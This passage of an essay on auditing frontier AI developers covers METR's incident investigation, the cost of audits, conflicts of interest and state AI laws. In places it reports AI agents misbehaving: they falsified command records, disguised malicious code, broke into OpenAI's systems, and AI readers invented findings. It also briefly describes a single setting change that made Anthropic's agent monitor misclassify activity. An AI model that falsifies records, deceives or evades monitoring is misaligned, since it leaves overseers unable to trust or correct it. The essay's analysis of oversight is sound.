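In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but a raw record can evidently be false even when nobody at the company has lied.

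Reading the records was an even bigger problem because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit.

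These AI readers were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When an attacking agent submitted malicious code under an innocent description, the AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, so the investigators were partly relying on a model under investigation to summarize the evidence. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

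METR is surely right that the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI. But a reviewer should treat METR's general impressions of the agents with more caution than the facts its staff checked by hand. Future investigators could plant known incidents among the transcripts and see how many the AI readers find. Using a second model from another developer might also help, though the two models could make similar mistakes.

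OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems. The investigators couldn't question the main model, and OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behavior. The access at OpenAI was deeper than AAL-1 in some respects, but it covered a narrower subject and lasted less time than any of the four levels allow.

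An outside audit can find a lot in a few weeks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made the company much less likely to monitor it. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have struggled to find the flaw. In October, METR reported that two people had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, also in three weeks. Access therefore seems to matter more than a long engagement or a large team for finding flaws of this kind.

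### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An audit does little for safety if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. The reports contained 1,120 findings about advanced models, of which 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of those 179 (86%).

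They counted a response only if the company publicly described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding. A company that quietly fixed a flaw would count as not having responded. The 86% therefore measures how rarely outsiders can see a response, and the share of findings that companies ignored could be much lower. Stephen Casper, the study's first-listed author, also contributed to Brundage and colleagues' proposal and the paper on embedded assessments, so he was hardly neutral about stronger oversight. But he and his co-authors set their criteria in advance, and any company that has made unreported fixes could weaken their conclusion by publishing them.

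Governments didn't do much to fill the gap. The study found some sign that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings it tracked, but only one case led to binding action.

A reviewer can ask a developer for every significant finding from its last audit, what it changed in response, and who tested the change. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a formal version of this. The developer would send a record of its changes to the auditor and an oversight body. The auditor would then retest the system and check that the changes hadn't broken something else.

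### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

The auditor may also have reasons to go easy on the company. Some financial auditors have faked audits, as BF Borgers did, but an honest auditor can also soften a report to keep a client. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough because the auditor may still hope to be hired again next year. At AAL-3, they want someone other than the company to pay.

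In other industries, a common benchmark is that an auditor shouldn't get more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees from one client. This would be hard to meet in AI because there are so few leading developers. An auditor with five equally large clients would get 20% from each, and would need other customers to meet either limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. That may be realistic, but it would also let an auditor depend more on each client.

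An auditor that refuses payment can still depend on the developer. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building and it used the free credits. Its staff write that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Any auditor that a developer can decline to invite back faces the same pressure.

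A company's choice of auditor can bias the result even if every auditor is honest. If five auditors would judge a borderline model differently, and the company knows from experience which is the most lenient, it can hire that one every year. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. A regulator could instead assign auditors at random from an approved list, though the list for advanced AI would be short.

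The right to publish is a separate matter. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside evaluators working with OpenAI could publish freely about a released model if they tested it independently, but they needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before its release. OpenAI had reasons to protect its secrets, but such a rule also lets a company withhold bad news until customers are using the model.

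In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the scope and terms of the work. METR responded by stating at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues would let the company remove only sensitive information and leave editorial control with the evaluator. A reader of a redacted report should at least look for a statement like METR's, signed by the auditor and not the company.

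Charnock and colleagues also mention a contract term that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. This might persuade nervous companies to take part, but it would encourage selective reporting, since a developer could start three audits, keep the one it liked and withdraw from the others. If contracts include such a term, the auditor should be free to announce that an audit began and that the company ended it.

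### Penalties and insiders

A law against false statements makes lying riskier for developers, even if their system cards look the same as before. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban on misleading statements could cover some selective reporting, since a set of true results can still mislead. The law probably does little about superficial safety work that a developer describes accurately.

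California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets developers remove secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. An investigator who obtained the original could check whether the removed material was secret or only embarrassing to the developer.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bans the same kinds of false statement from January 2027. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The legislature replaced an earlier version of the law, so older summaries can be wrong. The final text does not require audits or cover whistleblowers. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Illinois has the same exemption, which should protect a careful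 developer that prints the wrong model's name beside a figure.

The fines are small compared with what a leading developer could gain from a release. In the earlier example of a fake worth $100 million, reviewers would have to catch 98% of fakes to deter a developer that faced no penalty. A $1 million fine lowers the required catch rate only to 97%. If a court counted ten false statements as ten violations, the fines in New York could reach $28 million and the required rate would fall to 77%. Lost customers and investors would probably cost a developer far more than either fine.

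Insiders may therefore matter more than fines, because they raise the chance of getting caught. If five employees know about a fake and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. With 20 employees, it is about 88%. Colleagues influence one another, so the true chances could be lower, but a fake that needs many accomplices is still riskier than one a manager can write alone.

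SB 53 protects some of these employees. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that they may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a serious danger. A false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law, so an employee who knows that the company published an account of a weapons trial that never took place should qualify for protection.

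The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines all three approaches. It bans false statements, protects whistleblowers and, from January 1, 2028, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, describe the methods and disclose any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

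The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. The law requires the developer to write a safety framework and follow it, so a developer could pass by following a weak one. But the section of the law that the auditor has to check also bans false statements, so a strict auditor could ask for the records behind a claim in a system card.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The developer must provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but may make the auditor read it on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Without notes, an auditor will find it harder to compare this year's files with last year's and spot any that were copied. State officials can ask to see the report, but the law entitles them only to a redacted version.

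The whistleblower section covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Others must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The outside auditor isn't on the list of people covered employees may tell, so an auditor in Illinois should ask the company to promise in writing that staff may speak to the audit team in private.

In practice, these audits may range from AAL-1 to AAL-2, since the law doesn't specify a level or a minimum length. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that lawmakers dropped audit requirements from the California and New York laws. The Illinois requirement may also change. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

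### The case against heavy auditing

Deep audits burden small developers more than large ones. If AAL-3 costs $5 million a year, a developer just large enough to fall under the Illinois audit rule would spend 1% of its revenue on it. A startup with $20 million in revenue would spend 5% on even a $1 million audit, and its engineers would have less time to improve the product because they would be answering the auditor's questions. Requiring deep audits of everyone could drive small developers out of the market and leave it to the companies that most need watching. Exempting small developers is also risky, because they too can release a dangerous model. The best compromise for them may be a narrower test of the few abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

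Secrecy is a more serious objection for the largest developers. An auditor who can examine a model's weights could lose them, and one who works in the company's offices may overhear plans that would be valuable to a competitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves used a stolen METR access key for three weeks. METR found no evidence that they had reached sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably worry that a more valuable key would have given them access to it.

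Charnock and colleagues reply that it can be safer for auditors to work inside the company than remotely, because they can use the company's devices and leave the data where it is. They also suggest a waiting period before an auditor may join a competitor. Employees can often join one immediately, so a well-supervised auditor may pose less risk than an employee.

Lawyers may still advise an AI developer against a close audit, because the auditor's report could become evidence in a future lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues mention that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A competitor that refuses an audit avoids this risk, so a voluntary system puts the most open companies at a disadvantage. This is a good argument for requiring audits of every large developer.

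The shortage of auditors will be harder to solve. Audits require people who understand AI, security and how companies make decisions, and many experts hold shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company and require others on the team to disclose theirs. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to take staff away from other work, including pre-release tests of new models. If Illinois creates demand for audits faster than auditors can train, developers may get quick, shallow audits from firms that have never examined an AI model. A company could then advertise itself as "independently audited", and customers might trust it more than if it had no audit.

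Not every claim needs the deepest audit available. A regulator could require a cheap audit of every release and choose some at random for a much deeper one. If the deep audit catches 80% of fakes and the regulator chooses half of all releases, the chance of catching a fake is at least 40%. In the earlier example, a $200 million penalty would deter the developer if the chance of getting caught was about one in three, so 40% is enough. This would take half as many expert auditors as a deep audit of every release, but it works only if the developer can't find out in advance which releases they will examine.
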